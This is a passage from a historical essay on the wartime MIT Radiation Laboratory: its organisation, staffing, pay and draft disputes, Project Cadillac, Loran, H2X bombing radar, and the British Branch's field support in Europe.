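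DuBridge gave a rosier account in Henney's volume after the war, naming "friendly cooperation" as the most essential feature of the laboratory's operations. He and Guerlac could both be right, since people can argue over priorities and still help each other. But directors tend not to hear about disputes that people give up on, so Guerlac's account is probably closer to what daily work was like.

The laboratory adapted the antenna that Alvarez had improved for the early-warning radar, building a 16-foot version for Eagle, a radar for bombing through cloud. Its beam was only 0.4 degrees wide, narrow enough to distinguish city blocks. Some people's doubts that such an unusual antenna would work, along with competing priorities, delayed Eagle until it was too late for extensive use in Europe. The idea had spread from a ground radar to an airborne one, but good contact between groups was not enough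 to get it adopted quickly.

### When the leaders left

Some divisions that had been built around particular people soon had to work without them. Bacher, Bainbridge and Alvarez, three of the first ten division heads, left for Los Alamos, beginning with Bacher in mid-1943.

After Bacher left, the laboratory turned Alvarez's special systems division into a beacon division under Turner. When a radar beacon receives a pulse from a radar, it sends back a pulse of its own. This pulse is much stronger than an echo and can carry a code, so an aircraft's crew can use it to find an airfield from far away. Beacons are a much clearer category than special systems, which suggests that the original division had depended heavily on Alvarez.

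Leadership of ground and ship radar changed even more often. Bainbridge had led the work in Division 8, but it eventually moved to the former systems engineering and production division. That division had four heads in less than four years: Marshall, Ernest Pollard, Raymond Herb and Jabez Street.

These changes don't seem to have stopped the laboratory's work. Its bombing radar first led American aircraft to a German target in November 1943, a few months after Bacher left the division responsible for receivers. This is only weak evidence, because much of the design was finished before he left. But the component groups' expertise did not depend on a single division head, and other laboratory members could take over without recruiting a new staff.

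### Project Cadillac

Project Cadillac was the laboratory's largest project and a severe test of whether its divisions could work together. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so a ship's radar cannot see far beyond the horizon. The distance to the horizon in miles is roughly the square root of twice the antenna's height in feet. That is about 14 miles from a mast 100 feet high and about 200 miles from an aircraft at 20,000 feet.

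Japanese pilots took advantage of this by flying low towards American ships. A committee of the Army and Navy had recommended putting a radar in an aircraft in June 1942, but other projects came first. The Navy formally requested one in February 1944, and the suicide attacks that began that autumn made the work much more urgent. Jerome Wiesner led the project, which was named after the mountain in Maine where the laboratory tested some of the equipment.

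The radar went into a torpedo bomber. The designers removed the plane's guns, armour and ball turret to make room for 2,300 pounds of electronics, and mounted the antenna between the wheels in a housing eight feet across. The radar transmitted a million watts at a wavelength of ten centimetres. A radio link based on television sent the radar picture to a ship, where officers could follow all the aircraft in the area and direct fighters towards the enemy.

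Most of these parts affected one another. A heavier transmitter left less weight for the radio link, for example, and the ship's displays had to match the picture that the aircraft sent. Nine of the laboratory's eleven divisions contributed, which must have been nearly all of the technical ones, since some divisions were administrative. In the summer of 1945, the project took about 20 percent of technical staff time, equivalent to roughly 240 scientists and engineers working full time, and 160 Navy officers and enlisted men worked on it too.

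Cadillac's first production system took thirteen months from the Navy's request. General Electric had taken just as long to produce the first SCR-584, even though it started from a working prototype and Cadillac's designers had only some earlier work to build on. In trials on the aircraft carrier *Ranger*, the system detected single aircraft flying at 500 feet at ranges of 45 to 70 miles, about twice the range of the best shipboard radars. With the radar at 20,000 feet, it detected destroyers 200 miles away, a sixfold improvement.

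Cadillac was both an airborne and a shipboard system, so Bowen's plan would have made it harder to organize. Two independent units would have had to agree on who led the project, how the link between the airborne and shipboard parts worked, and which unit gave up people. In the actual laboratory, Wiesner could draw on component groups that already served both kinds of radar.

Cadillac is less useful as a guide to ordinary projects because the Navy strongly supported it. Its leaders could therefore expect cooperation that the designers of a less urgent radar would have had to bargain for.

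The laboratory's radars for aiming guns from aircraft went much worse, and saw no significant combat. In a later assessment, the laboratory partly blamed divided responsibility, because different NDRC divisions were in charge of the radars and the gunsights. Unlike Wiesner's colleagues, the people designing the radars and gunsights had no common Steering Committee to settle disagreements. The laboratory also blamed overambitious designs, overworked military testers and changes in tactics that reduced demand. It is hard to say how much the divided responsibility mattered, especially since the SCR-584 succeeded with a computer from Bell Laboratories, a separate organization.

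### Loran and its 73 people

The Loran navigation group needed hardly any of this coordination. It began under Melville Eastham, who by the end of the war was also on the NDRC committee that supervised the laboratory, as Henney's volume records. The group's 73 people were less than 2 percent of the laboratory's peak workforce, yet by 1945 Loran covered about 30 percent of the Earth's surface.

Loran worked by comparing the arrival times of radio pulses. Two stations a long way apart sent out pulses in a fixed rhythm. A navigator measured the time between receiving one station's pulse and the other's, which placed him somewhere on a hyperbola, a curve along which that time difference was the same. A second pair of stations gave him another curve, and he was where the two crossed. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond, so a one-microsecond error in the time difference moved the curve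 by about 150 metres on the line between the stations, and by more elsewhere.

The system therefore depended on very precise timing circuits, which the group developed itself. Because the system worked at much longer wavelengths, the group had little use for the laboratory's magnetrons, waveguides or dish antennas. The people designing the ships' receivers did not need to know how the transmitting stations worked inside, as long as everyone used the same frequencies and timing.

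The Loran group was in effect a small version of Bowen's vertical unit, responsible for everything from circuits to stations. A Navy airship carried the receiver over the Atlantic for the first full-scale test in June 1942, and four stations began regular service that October. The group later found that signals reflected from the upper atmosphere could synchronize stations up to 1,240 miles apart. British bombers used this version over Germany at night from October 1944.

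Bowen's plan suited Loran because the group shared few parts with the rest of the laboratory. Most of the laboratory's microwave radars had many parts in common, so the component divisions saved work that three separate units would have had to repeat. When the laboratory made Loran its own division, it did not have to take receiver or magnetron specialists away from other groups.

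## Hiring, paying and keeping several thousand people

The divisions that DuBridge set up in March 1942 needed more people than the founders could find through their friends. For the rest of the war, the laboratory had to find recruits, teach them about microwaves and keep them from leaving for better pay or the Army. Some of its measures only supplied labour, while others also helped keep the work coherent, mostly by retaining people who already knew how it fitted together.

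### Who worked there in August 1945

Guerlac's count for August 1945 has three categories:

| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Staff members (scientists and engineers) | 1,189 | 30.5% |
| Other men | 1,301 | 33.4% |
| Other women | 1,407 | 36.1% |

The usual figure for women's share of the workforce is 36 percent. That matches the last row alone, so it leaves out any women among the 1,189 staff members. At least six women held research positions, so the true share was higher, but probably not by much, since raising it by one percentage point would take 39 women on the research staff.

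The count also covers only the laboratory's own employees. By the end of the war, the Army and Navy had assigned another 304 people and 95 aircraft to its flight tests.

About seven in ten employees were not scientists or engineers, and DuBridge had mixed feelings about their influence. Hackaday quotes him as saying that the lab's policy was to keep scientists free of non-scientific control, and that the policy began to slip in the lab's last year or two, too late to harm any important work. He may have been thinking of the rules on pay, hiring and the draft, which an organization of thirty people mostly doesn't need.

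### How many people left

In all, 6,215 people worked at the laboratory. If nearly all of them had joined by August 1945, about 2,300 had left by then and about 3,900 remained. The monthly headcounts up to that point add up to roughly 8,900 person-years, so on average about a quarter of the workforce left each year.

Hiring therefore slowed much less than growth did. From the start of 1944 to August 1945 the laboratory gained about 60 people a month, compared with about 100 a month in 1942. But if a quarter of its people left each year, it also had to replace about 70 a month, which meant hiring about 130. The same calculation gives nearly the same number for 1942, because the laboratory was smaller then and had fewer leavers to replace.

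The laboratory gained more experienced people who could teach the recruits. People who had worked there for less than a year made up nearly three-quarters of the workforce at the end of 1942, but probably a little over a third by August 1945.

The effect on coherence depends on who left. A new technician might learn to assemble pulsers in a few weeks, but someone who had worked on receivers since 1941 also knew which designs had failed and whom to ask about antennas. Most of the laboratory's scientists probably stayed, because the draft mainly took technicians, draughtsmen and mechanics, although some leaders left for Los Alamos. Vannevar Bush wrote in his foreword to Baxter that the scientists and engineers who came together in 1940 "stayed together and finished the job," but he was celebrating OSRD as a whole. Someone could settle whether most of the laboratory's scientists stayed by comparing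 the 1,189 people on the staff at the peak with the names in a printed directory, catalogued as the American Institute of Physics' *Radiation laboratory staff members, 1940-1945*.

The military services assigned at least one officer to work with OSRD's scientists on each project. Baxter found that these officers' success varied with how well they knew the work and how long they served before their next posting, which suggests that faster turnover among the scientists would also have hurt the work.

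### Recruits from outside physics

The United States did not have enough physicists to fill the laboratory. Time magazine reported during the mobilization that about 1,500 physicists, one in four, were already working on defence, and that about 100 more were joining them each month. That implies a national total of about 6,000. At its peak, the laboratory's research staff equalled a fifth of that total, and the atomic bomb project and other weapons laboratories wanted physicists too.

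In the spring of 1943, Karl Compton led a mission to Britain that agreed how the two countries would divide up radar research to avoid duplicating work. Baxter credits these agreements with important savings in scientific manpower.

The laboratory also hired more widely. By 1945 its staff came from sixty-nine academic institutions and from fields that included physiology, political science, architecture, music, mathematics, anthropology and astronomy. The economist Paul Samuelson worked there. MIT News describes the laboratory as one for scientists "from every discipline", which fits these later years much better than its first winter.

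Some of these recruits had more relevant skills than their fields suggest. A physiologist who had recorded nerve impulses already knew how to amplify faint, brief electrical signals, which is much of what a radar receiver does. An astronomer was used to measuring positions precisely and estimating the errors. A political scientist would have had more to learn, but by 1943 a lot of the work was testing, training and dealing with the armed services, much of which didn't require a physics degree.

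Physicists nevertheless stayed in charge. Guerlac called the laboratory "a physicist's world, run for, and as completely as possible by, physicists." This probably made it easier to absorb people from so many backgrounds, because the leaders still shared habits from the 1930s and could settle many things informally. It also meant that a talented engineer or physiologist had less chance of running a division.

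Hiring from more places and fields gave the laboratory more workers but probably made coherence harder to maintain. The first thirty physicists arrived with similar training and many mutual friends, while later recruits had to acquire a shared training and friendships there.

### Learning microwaves on the job

Guyford Stever, who later became a liaison officer in London, had very little time to learn about radar before he had to teach it. He had just finished a doctorate at Caltech on cosmic rays and the electrical discharge in Geiger counters, and he turned down a teaching post at Stanford to follow his thesis adviser, Victor Neher, to the Radiation Laboratory. In the IEEE History Center's *H. Guyford Stever* (1993), he recalled that he had barely started work on pulsers when William Barrow, an MIT professor of electrical engineering, recruited him to help set up a radar school for military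 officers.

The first class arrived in September 1941 for a three-month course. Stever and the other instructors taught with whatever radars they could find and wrote the course material as fast as they could. The students ranged from recent Naval Academy graduates to senior colonels, and Stever called them "a motley crew." Harvard and Bowdoin College then began preparatory courses, and the second class arrived much better prepared.

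The laboratory's own scientists seem to have learned mostly from the people they worked with. Grouping the staff by component made this easier, because someone who joined the receiver group could start with one part of a radar and sit among people who worked only on that part. A recruit to a systems group had to understand the whole set, but could take questions to the component groups or, like anyone else at the laboratory, to Rabi.

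Learning this way took no time to organize, and recruits could be useful while they learned. But it was much less effective at showing them how their work fitted into the rest of the programme, which is probably why the staff had to ask DuBridge for a lecture on American radar in 1943. A regular lecture for newcomers would have taken little effort and might have done more for coherence than any other training the laboratory could have offered. According to Hackaday, the laboratory also held weekly teletype conferences with colleagues abroad, but these probably helped experienced staff more than new recruits.

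Written instructions would not have been enough, as the laboratory found when it tried to copy British crystal detectors. In 1943 Jerrold Zacharias cabled Stever in London that the Americans thought they were making the crystals exactly as the British did, but were getting less reliable results. Stever spent a day at the British General Electric factory comparing the two processes step by step with its chief engineer. They found no difference until they noticed that the woman packing the finished crystals tapped each one lightly on the table before boxing it, because, she told them, "we get better returns that way."

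Stever reported this to Zacharias and later recalled that it solved the problem. He was telling a good story fifty years later, so the events may have been less simple, but his account fits the laboratory's experience with factory copies of its radars. The engineers' understanding of the process did not include the packer's tap, so a newcomer could have learned it only by watching her.

The laboratory did not organize a full written record until the war was nearly over. Rabi proposed one in the autumn of 1944 because he worried that otherwise only Bell Laboratories would know all of the technology. About 250 staff members, a fifth of the peak number, stayed on as authors and editors, and the resulting 28 volumes came out between 1947 and 1953. Electronics engineers used them for a generation, but they came too late to train people who joined the laboratory during the war.

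### Pay for academics and engineers

Academics on leave received salaries tied to what their universities paid them, while the laboratory had to pay recruits from industry more.

The academic rule made sense. Professors neither gained nor lost money by doing war work, so they had no financial reason to stay away from their universities afterwards. DuBridge and Wheeler Loomis also didn't have to decide what each physicist was worth in the first hectic months, when nobody knew who would be good at radar. Many of the physicists came to help defeat Germany, so the laboratory didn't need to outbid anyone for them.

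Many engineers in industry, however, were already doing war work at their companies, some of it on radar, so they could contribute just as much by staying there. After Pearl Harbor the laboratory needed their experience of designing equipment for factory production, and it had few other ways to attract them.

Under the two rules, people doing the same work at the same bench could receive very different pay. The academic rule also led to unequal pay among academics, because pay rose with a professor's rank and the wealth of his university. Neither had much to do with skill in microwaves, which was often greatest among younger scientists. Lawson, for example, was a young physicist whose university salary could hardly have reflected his work on the first radar.

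By 1942 the pay gap between academics and engineers was large enough that administrators feared morale would collapse. A restructuring that year allowed merit increases for selected people. A single pay scale would have been fairer in principle, but the laboratory would have had to either raise the pay of hundreds of academics to match the engineers or offer the engineers less and lose some of them. Merit increases cost less and could go first to the people with the strongest complaints. But somebody had to choose who deserved one, and those passed over might resent it more than they had resented the old pay rule.

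It's hard to tell how well the increases worked, because the laboratory also offered things that academics couldn't easily get elsewhere. The historian Daniel Kevles points out that a staff member could get new instruments just by signing an order, whereas before the war the same purchase might have taken long faculty discussions. Members also drank together on Friday evenings at the Commander Hotel, which they called "Project Four" because the laboratory had started with three projects. These evenings must have helped the early staff get to know one another, but they could not have done the same for several thousand people.

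Paying engineers more was a way to recruit them. The merit increases brought in few people, but they probably helped keep the component and systems groups working together, because these groups depended on each other's goodwill. A receiver designer who felt underpaid could easily have become less willing to drop his own work to help an engineer who earned more.

### The draft and the fifty men

In the spring of 1944 the Massachusetts director of Selective Service, the agency that ran the draft, demanded fifty men from the laboratory, less than 2 percent of its workforce.

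The director had a reasonable case. The Army was about to invade France, and men of the same age from the same towns were going to fight there. He could not easily judge which physicists were indispensable, and the universities' record gave him little reason to trust their word. In August 1942, The Harvard Crimson's *Give Us the Blueprints* reported that the armed forces let each university set its own standard for recommending exemptions. Some asked for deferments for almost all of their students, whatever the subject, while Harvard did not request them even for its technicians. The director could also expect an employer with nearly 3,000 people to manage without fifty of them, as other employers had to.

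Karl Compton protested directly to Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War. He wrote that morale was at "an all-time low" and that the draft had accounted for "nine tenths" of his most effective colleagues' worries. Microwave radar relied heavily on young scientists because many older ones had no training in the new techniques, so the people hardest to replace were often of draft age. The laboratory was also preparing early-warning radars for the invasion and had just begun Project Cadillac.

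Compton's brother Arthur, a physicist at the University of Chicago, made a much stronger claim for physicists. According to Time magazine, he thought a hundred of them might be worth more in modern warfare than a million infantrymen. By that estimate, the fifty men would have been worth more than half a million soldiers. Nobody could have checked that figure, and a draft official had no reason to accept it.

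Bush and OSRD intervened, and the laboratory kept the men. It might have managed without them, as it had after several division heads left for Los Alamos. But DuBridge had agreed to let Bacher and Bainbridge go, and their colleagues could plan for their departure. The draft could take someone in the middle of a project, and every other young man in the laboratory would have had reason to think he was next. Compton was arguing for his own institution and probably exaggerated, but he was right to worry about the rest of the staff as well as the fifty men on the list.

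This measure probably did more for coherence than any other the laboratory took to keep its workforce. At its usual rate of hiring, the laboratory could have filled fifty places within a couple of weeks, but the new recruits would not have known the history of each design or the people in other groups.

### Women in technical work and in research

The laboratory could not protect everyone from the draft, so it recruited and trained women to replace the male technicians, draughtsmen and mechanics who left. By the end of the war, about as many women worked in technical jobs that men had traditionally held as in secretarial and clerical jobs. If nearly all of the 1,407 women outside the research staff worked in these two kinds of job, about 700 were in technical ones. Women therefore probably made up at least a third of the technicians, draughtsmen and shop workers, even if all 1,301 men outside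 the research staff did such work.

MIT Black History's group portrait *Radiation Lab Group 23, 1945* shows the airport maintenance group at Bedford and names two of its women, Lauretta Reid and Louise Gaskins. Another portrait in the archive, *Radiation Lab Group 36 trainees, 1945*, shows that the laboratory had a numbered group for trainees by then. According to the archive, MIT recruited more Black people and more women to the research staff of its wartime laboratories as men enlisted. The archive gives no numbers, so the increase may have been small.

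The women trained as technicians mainly replaced workers the laboratory was losing, and each had to learn the job from the beginning. But training them also helped the laboratory keep its scientists, because Compton would have found it much harder to argue that fifty particular men were irreplaceable if the laboratory had also insisted on keeping every male mechanic.

Women had far fewer opportunities in research. The historian Margaret Rossiter argues that OSRD "grossly underutilized its women scientists" and often gave women qualified for research administrative work instead. She was writing about OSRD's projects in general and did not survey the Radiation Laboratory's staff, so her judgement may not describe the laboratory accurately. The women known to have done research there include Pauline Morrow Austin and the astronomer Henrietta Swope in the Loran group, Yael Dowker on antennas,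 Dorothy Gillette in the Experimental Systems Group, Wang Ming-chen in the theory group, and Monica Healea.

Few women had physics doctorates in 1940, so even a laboratory that recruited fairly would have had many more men than women on its research staff. But recruiting through acquaintances probably further reduced the number of women considered, since nearly all of the founders' friends in physics were men. By 1944 trained people were so scarce that the laboratory was appealing to the War Department to keep fifty young men, which makes it even more likely that overlooking qualified women was a serious mistake.

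## A standing field laboratory or visiting specialists: staying in touch with users

After working to recruit scientists and keep them from the draft, the laboratory's leaders had to decide how many to send overseas. Few people at the front knew how to install, repair or use the new radars, but sending scientists to help them left fewer in Cambridge. From 1943 this help took two main forms. The laboratory ran a permanent branch in England, while Edward Bowles, who had left MIT to advise the Secretary of War, preferred to find out what each command needed and then send a few specialists.

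### Why untested sets needed their makers

Crash production skipped much of the work that normally exposed a prototype's faults before troops received it. By 1943 the laboratory was sending some hand-built sets straight to the front before anyone had tested them systematically, so the first users were likely to discover the faults in combat.

The people who built a crash set were often the only ones who knew how to install it properly. A mechanic would ordinarily fix a dead receiver by looking up the fault in a manual and fitting a spare part. But a crash set might not have a manual yet, and two sets from the same batch could differ if the builders had improved the design halfway through.

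The makers could also learn things in the field that they couldn't in Cambridge. If a radar performs worse in a squadron than in its tests, the cause might be a weak tube, a badly trained operator or a commander using it for the wrong job. A written complaint often won't show which, but someone who has flown with the crew can usually tell. Louis Ridenour later admitted that he and his technical colleagues had tended "to overemphasize the importance of gadgetry" and ignore how people used it.

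A designer in Cambridge could easily forget that each new device gave a busy crew more work. Guyford Stever saw crews react to one in July 1943, when he and Luis Alvarez visited a British bomber station. An officer told the crews that they would drop bundles of aluminium foil that night, for the first time, to fill German radar screens with false echoes. Stever told the IEEE History Center that the crews were furious at having one more thing to do. All the station's aircraft came back, and the crews quickly came to like the foil.

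### From individual postings to a British Branch

The laboratory began by sending people to England one at a time. Kenneth Bainbridge arrived in March 1941 to study British radar, less than three weeks after the NDRC opened its London office. Frank Lewis took over as liaison officer in May, and David Langmuir in September 1942. Stever joined Langmuir at the beginning of 1943. His journey took nineteen days because his flying boat from New York was delayed in Bermuda, the Azores, Lisbon and Ireland.

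At first Stever mostly passed technical information between British and American laboratories. When Karl Compton's mission came to Britain that spring, Stever and Langmuir gave its members a pocket-sized book listing the characteristics of every British radar, one to a page. Their British hosts were appalled to see so many secrets in a book that a visitor could easily lose. Stever once left his own notebook in a taxi outside the Air Ministry and had to sprint after the taxi.

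The British had reason to worry, and secrecy was also an argument for keeping scientists in England. Information about German radar and jamming was so secret that it was hard to send across the Atlantic. In England, scientists could discuss it with the officers who had collected it, often before anyone had written a report.

The visits also changed during 1943. Stever recalled that people first came alone to exchange ideas, but later brought projects and equipment to test with the British or American forces. Two liaison officers in London could arrange introductions for these teams but couldn't give them a workshop, spare parts or aircraft.

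Compton's mission recommended setting up two American laboratories, one for radar and one for countermeasures such as jamming, in Great Malvern, where TRE was based. In August, Louis Turner, another member of the Radiation Laboratory, discussed the arrangements with TRE's superintendent, A. P. Rowe. DuBridge formally requested the radar laboratory on 9 September, and the NDRC approved it on 1 October.

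The new British Branch was a regular division of the laboratory, and its director reported directly to DuBridge. He could ask Cambridge for people and parts much like any other division head. MIT also authorized spending in Britain under the laboratory's existing contract, so the Branch didn't have to wait for a new one.

The Branch's director had full authority over the American staff in England. This made sense because DuBridge, an ocean away, could hardly judge whether a bomber group's faulty receivers were more urgent than a new ground station. The Branch risked drifting away from the laboratory's priorities, but it relied too heavily on equipment from Cambridge, Massachusetts, to drift far.

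The Branch gave first priority to American forces in Europe. Without this rule, it might have become another department of TRE, which was next door and had plenty of problems for it to work on. Harvard administered the countermeasures laboratory separately. That laboratory started with about thirty people and, according to Baxter, grew to sixty-eight.

### Malvern, Paris and relations with TRE

Lauriston Marshall, the Branch's first director, arrived on 20 September 1943, before the NDRC had approved the Branch. He spent much of his time on official business in London, and a business manager, Theodore Anderson, handled daily administration at Malvern. Stever remembered small battles over who controlled what between Marshall and Bennett Archambault, the head of OSRD's London Mission. Archambault's office had handled the laboratory's dealings with the British and American services for two years,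 but Stever soon realized that the Branch would make its own contacts.

John Trump, who had represented the NDRC at the laboratory, replaced Marshall in February 1944 with instructions to reorganize and expand the Branch. He got on well with Archambault, and Stever credited the two of them with settling the dispute. It probably helped that they worked for the same agency. The historian Daniel Kevles describes Trump as charming and patient. Trump was also demanding. He felt that "holidays are immoral, at least for Americans," and kept the Branch open on British holidays.

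By July 1944 the Branch had 99 people. The laboratory employed 78 of them, about one in forty of its workforce. Another 11 represented manufacturers and helped the services with factory-built sets, and 10 were British employees supplied by TRE. They shared 7,300 square feet in six brick huts, though many of them were usually away. That was about 74 square feet per person, even less than the staff in Cambridge had in the crowded summer of 1941.

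Accounts that draw on Guerlac's history conflict about how many people worked in the field. They describe a majority as "perpetually in the field", but also put half to two-thirds of the staff at Malvern, which would leave only 33 to 50 people elsewhere. Both could be true if the first description refers only to the scientists and engineers who worked on complete radars, since the people who stayed at Malvern were mainly administrators, secretaries, shop workers and component specialists.

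The Branch had divisions for airborne radar, ground radar, navigation and components, so it repeated the compromise DuBridge had reached in March 1942. The component specialists served the other three divisions, so someone at an airfield with a failing receiver could ask them for help instead of waiting for Cambridge. With 99 people, the Branch needed this arrangement less than a laboratory of thousands did, but staff arriving from the parent laboratory already knew how it worked.

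In September 1944, after the liberation of Paris, the Branch set up an Advanced Service Base in a French radio company's factory. The company's director, Maurice Ponte, was an expert on magnetrons. The base began with a few tools and a small stockroom. Early in 1945, five transport aircraft flew in machine tools and mechanics from England. Raymond Herb ran the base. It repaired equipment for projects across the continent and served as headquarters for staff permanently assigned to the tactical air forces. Those staff worked close behind the front, and Baxter reports that they often came under fire.

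The Branch worked less closely with TRE than its founders had intended. TRE let it use the experimental airfield at Defford, lent it staff and sometimes bought scarce supplies for it. The two laboratories also exchanged useful information, but Guerlac wrote that each was "predominantly absorbed in its own problems."

This was a predictable result of giving American forces first priority and sending so many of the staff to their airfields. It probably did little harm, since the Branch existed mainly to help American users. If its founders had known how little joint work there would be, they might reasonably have put it nearer the bomber bases, though using TRE's airfield and buying supplies would then have been harder.

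### What the Branch could do from England

The Branch's best joint work with TRE was on Oboe, a British system for bombing targets that the crew couldn't see. Two ground stations in England tracked a bomber as it flew along a curved path towards the target, and signalled when to release the bombs. Baxter writes that operators in trucks in Britain could locate an aircraft over the Ruhr to within a few yards, much more accurately than its own crew could.

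The Branch supervised the installation of Oboe in two types of American bomber, trained eighteen crews and maintained the equipment until the Air Force could do so in the summer of 1944. This is a good example of a permanent laboratory doing a temporary job. When the system needed more powerful transmitters, the Branch proposed using the SCR-584, the gun-laying radar, as a ground station. The Cambridge laboratory sent modification kits, and the two laboratories converted eight sets together.

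The Branch could also combine equipment already in England. In the spring of 1944, the Eighth Air Force, which bombed Germany from English bases, wanted a more accurate way to attack small targets. The Branch improvised a system called Micro-H, which used a bomber's standard radar to measure the aircraft's position from beacons on the ground. Aircraft that already carried the radar needed no modification. A specialist without equipment might have thought of Micro-H, but would have needed somebody else's workshop and beacons to try it.

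The SCR-584 was then also used to guide fighter-bombers. Controllers who knew a target's position could track a friendly plane on the radar and radio course corrections to its pilot. This let pilots attack camouflaged positions that they would never have found by eye in a short attack. On 25 June 1944, British Typhoons dive-bombed a target on a controller's countdown while observers listened over a loudspeaker. The first working system reached Normandy two weeks later.

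By comparison, American forces first used the SCR-584 in combat 22 months after the Army first ordered it. The comparison is a little unfair because the Army had to wait for a factory to build its order, while the Branch was finding a new use for existing radars. But it shows how fast a change could reach the front when the engineers, the equipment and the officers who wanted it were all in the same place.

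In October 1944, cloud and rain grounded most Allied fighters while German tanks were pushing back some of General Patton's forces. Radar controllers guided two squadrons of volunteers to the battle. The aircraft came out of the cloud above the tanks, destroyed at least six and drove off the rest.

### H2X over Germany

The Branch's largest early job was to keep a bombing radar called H2X working. This work took up about half of its effort in the winter of 1943–44.

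The Eighth Air Force bombed by day and aimed by eye, so before the autumn of 1943, cloud over northern Europe limited it to no more than one or two days of operations a month in winter, according to Baxter. The British already had a ten-centimetre radar, H2S, that drew a rough map of the ground on a screen in the aircraft. Water looked black, while coastlines and towns looked bright because they scattered more of the pulse back.

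H2X did the same at a wavelength of three centimetres and gave a sharper picture. At ten miles, the beam from an antenna one metre across is about a mile wide with a ten-centimetre wavelength and about a third of a mile wide with a three-centimetre one. A narrower beam blurs the edges of a lake or harbour less, so an operator can more easily match the picture to his map.

The laboratory built twenty H2X sets by hand while Philco engineered the production version. Twelve B-17 bombers carrying early sets arrived at Alconbury in England in early October 1943, as the NDRC was approving the Branch. Two members of the laboratory came with them to keep the equipment running.

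On 3 November nine of these aircraft led an attack on the docks at Wilhelmshaven, a port that bombers aiming by eye had failed to hit in eight earlier raids. Cloud rose to 20,000 feet. Each radar-equipped aircraft led a combat wing of 60 bombers, and their crews dropped their bombs when they saw its markers. A burnt-out crystal in one hand-built set could have left 60 bombers without a guide. That was a good reason to spare two people from Cambridge to look after a dozen radars.

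Over the next two months, aircraft equipped with H2X led fifteen large missions. By the end of 1943, aircraft carrying the original dozen sets were leading 90 percent of American bombing missions from England. In March 1944, 181 of the 191 H2X aircraft that took off reached their assigned targets.

Finding the target city was much easier than hitting a particular factory in it. Bombing errors with H2X radar averaged about two miles. The Air Forces defined a precision target as a circle 1,000 feet in radius, so the average error was more than ten times that radius. If the bombs scattered in the usual bell-shaped pattern, fewer than one in a hundred would have landed inside the circle. Across the whole American campaign, about one in five bombs aimed at such targets landed inside it.

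General Jimmy Doolittle said he would rather send a hundred aircraft to do a job that needed ten than wait for better equipment. By these figures, even a hundred planes would have been too few for a small target, though his ratio was more realistic for a dockyard several miles long. The bombs that missed often fell on the surrounding city. With H2X, the Eighth Air Force could keep attacking through the winter, but it could not bomb accurately through cloud.

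The radar's design does not account for most of the error, since its beam was probably less than half a mile wide at the distances from which crews dropped their bombs. Much of the rest must have come from wind, the timing of the release, the spread of the formation and mistakes in reading the screen.

Milton White, who later headed the laboratory's airborne division, criticized the training of the operators. Training seems a reasonable thing to improve, since an operator had to recognize a city from a few bright patches on the screen while the aircraft was under fire. Many hours of practice on his existing radar set would have helped him more than a better-designed one.

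The Branch did some work on this problem, building a trainer for operators to practise on and a prototype camera to record what they saw on the radar screen. A school in England eventually trained 75 operators a month. Bombers in the Pacific navigated successfully by a version of H2X, and Baxter credited much of that success to their commanders' emphasis on teaching crews what radar could and could not do.

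### Bowles's advisory specialists

Bowles thought problems like these called for a different kind of help. In 1942, while working on the submarine war, he had warned against treating radar as a "magic gadget" that would produce results as soon as somebody installed it.

Bowles therefore started by visiting an overseas command, or sending someone, to find out what equipment and advice it needed. He then chose scientists and engineers from universities and industry and attached them to the commander's headquarters in what he called Advisory Specialist Groups. By the end of the war he had sent out more than seventy people, nearly as many as the Branch had in July 1944.

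A survey helped avoid sending scarce physicists where they weren't needed. The specialists could also go home when they finished, whereas a permanent laboratory has buildings and staff, and its director may look for reasons to keep it open. An adviser at headquarters could hear about an operation while the commander was still planning it and suggest a different use of radar, but an engineer repairing sets at an airfield would often learn of it only after the orders had arrived.

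Bowles could also choose people whose experience suited the commander's problem, even if they knew little about microwaves. He sent Hartley Rowe, the chief engineer of the United Fruit Company, to advise General Eisenhower's command, and had the physicist William Shockley study B-29 bomber operations. The Branch drew its staff mostly from one radar laboratory, so they were more likely to see a problem as one that radar could solve.

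In September 1944 Bowles wrote privately that he expected the Branch's people "to be unable to go beyond the bounds of technical comprehension" of operational problems. Ridenour's remark about gadgetry partly supports this. But Bowles was not impartial, because he had left the laboratory feeling that its physicists had pushed him aside, and he was running a rival organization.

The Branch's record is mixed on this point. Before the Microwave Early Warning radar went into use in England, two members of the laboratory, Milton Chaffee and A. G. Bagg, surveyed the stations from which the British directed their fighters. They made the good operational judgement that the radar should control attacks by friendly aircraft as well as warn of enemy ones. The Branch later fitted the installation into seventeen vehicles so that it could follow the armies across France. General Pete Quesada, who commanded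 fighter-bombers there, called it his best offensive weapon.

Chaffee and Bagg reached their conclusion by survey, as Bowles would have wanted. Air force officers also deserve part of the credit for such ideas, since Baxter says the laboratory's field staff helped the most alert officers work out new tactics. Radar engineers could evidently understand operations quite well if they spent enough time with the people who planned them.

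The same month Bowles expressed his doubts, General Carl Spaatz, who commanded the American strategic bombers in Europe, told his superior that the Branch was "one of the most important factors contributing to our success." This is strong evidence that the Branch was useful, because Spaatz had no obvious reason to flatter a civilian laboratory. But he was praising its "specialized technical assistance", and Bowles had not denied that the Branch was good at providing it.

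Bowles's method also had a practical weakness, because advisers at headquarters could recommend modifications but needed someone with a workshop to make them. For radar in Europe, the Branch often made them.

### Trump's two appointments

Both organizations worked for the same air forces, and their responsibilities sometimes overlapped. A commander could get one answer about radar from an adviser at his headquarters and another from the Branch's engineers at his airfields. For a while the two organizations relied on informal contacts, especially David Griggs, the geologist who had flown his own plane as a target for the rooftop radar in 1941. He had joined Bowles's staff and energetically put the Malvern laboratories in touch with air force commanders. The first head of the countermeasures laboratory had also moved to Spaatz's staff as an advisory specialist.

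In November 1944 Trump took over from Ridenour as the senior radar member of Bowles's advisory group in Europe, while remaining director of the Branch. Ridenour left with Bowles to survey what was needed in the Pacific. Trump could now hear about a problem at headquarters and assign the Branch's engineers to it without negotiating with a rival adviser. He could also pass on to the commander what they found at the airfields.

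The arrangement let Bowles keep an adviser at headquarters and the Branch keep its workshops and staff, so each side got much of what it wanted. It also put a lot of responsibility on one man, Trump, who might have favoured his own laboratory's solutions when advising a general. The arrangement seems to have worked mainly because he was acceptable to both organizations, much as he had been to the Branch and the London Mission.

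Even so, some people in Cambridge had begun to think that the Branch was no longer worth supporting. After the success in Normandy, many at the laboratory and at OSRD wanted to focus on the Pacific. Ridenour came back that autumn and argued strongly that cutting support for the Branch would hurt the war effort. As the senior radar man in Bowles's group, he had less reason than Trump to defend the Branch, although he also belonged to the laboratory.

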